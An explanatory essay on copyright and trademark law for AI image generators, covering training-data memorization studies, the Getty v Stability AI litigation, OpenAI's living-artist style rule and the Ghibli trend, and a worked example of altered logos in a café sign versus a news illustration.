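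A refusal rule that bans artists' names would stop many of these copies, but it would also block requests for pictures that imitate only an artist's style. The company could instead compare each generated picture with the artist's known works, using a filter like the one from Taniguchi and colleagues.

The artists also claim that the trained model is itself a copy of their works. They quote Stability's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, who said that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true. The dataset in question lists about five billion pictures, so if the file stored them all equally, each would get:

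$$\frac{2\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{5\times 10^{9}\ \text{pictures}} = 0.4\ \text{bytes per picture}$$

That is about three bits, while a single typed letter normally takes eight. But the file could hold a few pictures in detail if it kept almost nothing specific about the rest.

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors looked for those few in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the 350,000 most-repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and gave the model each picture's caption 500 times. Each attempt starts from different noise, so a caption should normally produce 500 different pictures. When a caption kept producing nearly the same picture, the researchers suspected memorization and compared the result with the original. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found near-copies of 109 training pictures, about one in 3,200 of those they tried.

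DeviantArt used this result in its defence, telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the model reproduced so few of the most-duplicated pictures, it was most unlikely to reproduce the artists' works. The artists dispute what the study implies, and Judge Orrick declined to settle the question before hearing evidence. DeviantArt has a good point about ordinary paintings, which appear in the training data far less often than the pictures that Carlini and co-authors tested. However, the researchers counted only near-exact copies, which would exclude a poster like Columbia's, let alone a Snoopy in a new pose. The number of infringing pictures could therefore be much higher than their count.

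A later paper, Ryan Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), describes "template verbatims". These are disguised variants that the user did not request, in which the model returns a training picture largely intact but changes one part of it. Webster obtained them from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney, among others, and found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. One likely reason is that shops often use a single photograph to sell a product in many colours or patterns. Duplicate-detection software may treat these as different pictures, but the model learns the part that stays the same.

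### Studio Ghibli and the living-artist rule

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025. Within a day or two, many people were posting family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman changed his profile picture to one of these images, and the White House posted one of a weeping woman under arrest.

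OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 in 2023 to decline requests for a living artist's style, and it kept this rule for the new generator. It told reporters that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". This distinction hardly works for Ghibli, because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, is still alive. A user who typed "Miyazaki" could expect a refusal, while one who typed "Ghibli" got probably much the same picture. Any filter that depends on names can be avoided by using a different name, and here OpenAI told users which other name would work.

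Critics of the images often quoted Miyazaki's remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself". He said this in 2016 about a demonstration of a zombie-like figure that crawled using its head, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks about people imitating his films.

Most of the Ghibli-style portraits probably didn't infringe US copyright by copying Ghibli's work. A picture of a family at the beach, with soft colours, round faces and big clouds, doesn't copy any particular frame. If the system added Totoro to the background, the picture would copy a character. The system might add him without being asked, since the word "Ghibli" is strongly associated with him. A company that permits a studio's style therefore needs to check the finished pictures for the studio's characters.

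The living-artist rule also stops protecting a painter when she dies, although copyright in her recent paintings lasts another 70 years. The rule makes more sense as a courtesy to artists still earning a living from their work. Even then, it does little for an illustrator with a few hundred readers, whose name the system may not recognize.

### Should styles stay free?

Rutkowski's experience illustrates what artists object to. By September 2022, weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, a website that collected its prompts had recorded his name about 93,000 times. He worried that people who searched for his work online would soon find mostly imitations. A generator trained on an artist's pictures can produce thousands of substitutes in a day, whereas a human imitator needs years of practice and can produce only so many paintings. The artist gets nothing for the pictures used in training.

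This harm may count in court even though copyright doesn't protect styles. The U.S. Copyright Office argued in its 2025 report on AI training that pictures in an artist's style can damage the market for that artist's work, and that this can weigh against the developer's fair use defence. Judges disagree. Judge Alsup, in the *Bartz* case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce more competition. Judge Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison and thought a flood of competing works could defeat fair use, although he ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence. If his view prevails, a company could owe artists for training on their pictures even if every picture it generates is lawful.

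One argument for leaving styles free is that nearly all artists start by imitating others, and whole movements consist of painters who adopted one another's methods. Ownership of a style would also be very hard to define. Someone would have to decide what separates Miyazaki's clouds from those of other Japanese animators, and Miyazaki had influences of his own. Companies with large legal departments would probably benefit most. If Disney owned its house style, it could threaten every illustrator who draws big-eyed princesses, including many of the people that a right in style is supposed to help.

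These objections are strong enough to rule out a general right in style. They are weaker against rules that apply only to AI companies, such as requiring them to pay for training or barring them from using living artists' names in advertising, because neither rule would stop a student from painting like Rutkowski.

### Getty's watermark on new pictures

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. Each picture on its websites has a watermark, a grey, see-through banner with the name Getty or that of its brand iStock, and only paying customers get a copy without it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put such a banner on new pictures. This is the same problem as with Snoopy, since the same banner appeared on millions of different training pictures.

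Getty sued Stability in London for infringing its copyrights and trade marks, but dropped much of the copyright case near the end of the trial in June 2025. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. This refusal rule gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim, but Stability had to block only the prompts in Getty's evidence, and other wordings may well have produced similar pictures.

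The trade mark claim went to judgment. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Smith (2025) found infringement based on three pictures. Two of them, the Spaceships Image and the Dreaming Image, had an iStock watermark that she considered identical to the registered mark. The third showed a Japanese temple garden with a Getty watermark that she found highly similar to the real one. Where a mark is only similar, English law requires a likelihood of confusion among average consumers, whom it presumes to be reasonably observant. They seldom see the two marks side by side, so they rely on imperfect memory.

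Smith thought that many users would be confused. People who used Stability's simple website might think that Getty had supplied the picture. Programmers would know that it had not, but many of them would assume that Stability had trained its model under a licence from Getty. This also counted as confusion, because it was a mistake about the connection between the two companies.

Stability replied that the watermarks were garbled. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that garbling can reduce confusion without removing it, and Smith did not find these three garbled enough to alert a user that something was wrong. Stability also argued that users controlled what the model produced. Smith rejected this because Stability had chosen the training data and alone controlled whether watermarks appeared, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The argument was particularly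 weak here, since users rarely ask for watermarks.

The finding is still narrow. Smith found no evidence that anyone outside the lawsuit had generated a watermark with either of two later versions of the model, and she dismissed a separate claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation. Nobody knows how many infringing watermarks British users produced. Getty's experiments could not measure this because they used Getty's own captions as prompts. Experts on both sides agreed that using those captions probably exaggerated how often watermarks appear, according to the law firm Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025). Later filters made watermarks rarer but did not eliminate them.

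### The copyright claim that failed

Getty kept one copyright claim to the end of the case. In the United Kingdom, a company can infringe copyright by importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have been unlawful. The usual example is a pirated DVD. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because Stability could not lawfully have trained it on Getty's photographs in the United Kingdom.

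Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model could qualify. But she held that an article must itself be a copy of the work to be an infringing copy. She found that Stable Diffusion has never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs, unlike a pirated DVD, which contains the film. Getty had accepted that the model contains no copies, so Smith did not have to decide how to treat results like those of Carlini and co-authors.

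In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on this point, which no court had considered before, but refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. By then Stability had retired every version of the model concerned. In 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week.

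Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to also address whether Stable Diffusion really contains no copies. It points to a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI, which treated song lyrics the model had memorized as copies inside it. The two judgments may conflict less than they seem to, because popular lyrics appear on many websites, which makes them more like Carlini's 109 pictures than like a typical Getty photograph.

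If Getty wins, a company could infringe copyright in Britain merely by supplying a model that it had trained abroad. Filtering the model's output would not prevent this, because the model itself would be the unlawful copy, whatever pictures it produced.

### Why logos need a different test

To decide whether a picture infringes copyright, a court compares it with the original. In most trade mark cases, the court considers what buyers will believe about who made or approved a product, so the same drawing of a logo can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Resemblance alone is not enough for infringement in either field. Smith noted that a sign which merely brings a trade mark to mind does not infringe by causing confusion, and Newman similarly held that Ralph Hinkley could remind viewers of Superman without infringing copyright.

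Many uses of a logo mislead nobody. A manager may put a competitor's logo on a slide that compares prices, and a newspaper may print a company's logo beside an article about it. American courts often apply a rule from a 1992 case, in which the pop group New Kids on the Block sued two newspapers for using its name in telephone polls about the band. The Ninth Circuit allowed the polls, holding that people may use a trade mark to refer to its owner if they can't easily identify the owner without it, use no more of it than they need, and don't suggest that the owner approves. The court added that a rival could compare its drink with Coca-Cola by name but could not copy the distinctive lettering. The manager's slide is therefore safer with the competitor's name in plain type, although the logo would rarely cause trouble at an internal meeting.

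A parody of a trademark receives less legal protection when a company uses it as a brand. In 2023, the Supreme Court considered a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with the name changed to "Bad Spaniels". It held that the ordinary test for consumer confusion applies when a company uses an altered mark to brand its own goods, although an obvious joke may make confusion less likely.

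### One altered logo in two places

Suppose a chain called Heron Coffee has a logo with a white heron in a green circle. The owner of an independent café asks an AI system for a sign like it, "but different enough to be legal". A newspaper asks the same system to illustrate an article about the chain closing fifty shops. The system treats exact logos as forbidden, so in both pictures it faces the heron the other way, makes the circle brown and changes the name to "Heron Bakery".

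| Logo in the picture | On the café's sign | In the news illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Customers think the café is a branch | Readers recognize the chain |
| Heron reversed, brown circle, "Heron Bakery" | Customers may think the chain has opened a bakery | Readers may think that a different business is closing |
| A kingfisher with new lettering and a new name | Customers see an independent café | Readers can't tell which company the article is about |

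The system should have drawn the kingfisher, because the small changes to the café's sign don't solve the problem and could make it worse. A regular customer of the chain who walks into an exact copy will soon notice that the menu, cups and loyalty card are wrong, and may suspect a fake. In "Heron Bakery", the same customer can easily explain these differences, because chains do open new businesses under similar names.

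In the newspaper, the exact logo is the least confusing choice, and an altered one could harm a real bakery with a similar name. The heron drawing may also be under copyright, but a newspaper that prints it once to identify the company has a good fair use argument. The café and the newspaper need opposite treatment, and the finished logo doesn't show which of them it is for. The system has to use the picture's purpose, which users often mention in their requests.

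An assistant can also avoid the problem by drawing the closed shop with a blank sign and leaving the designer to add the logo from the company's press page. That would suit Claude, which may not reproduce logos at all, and the heron will be correct. Image generators often distort small details, and a logo that is slightly wrong by accident can mislead readers as easily as one changed on purpose.
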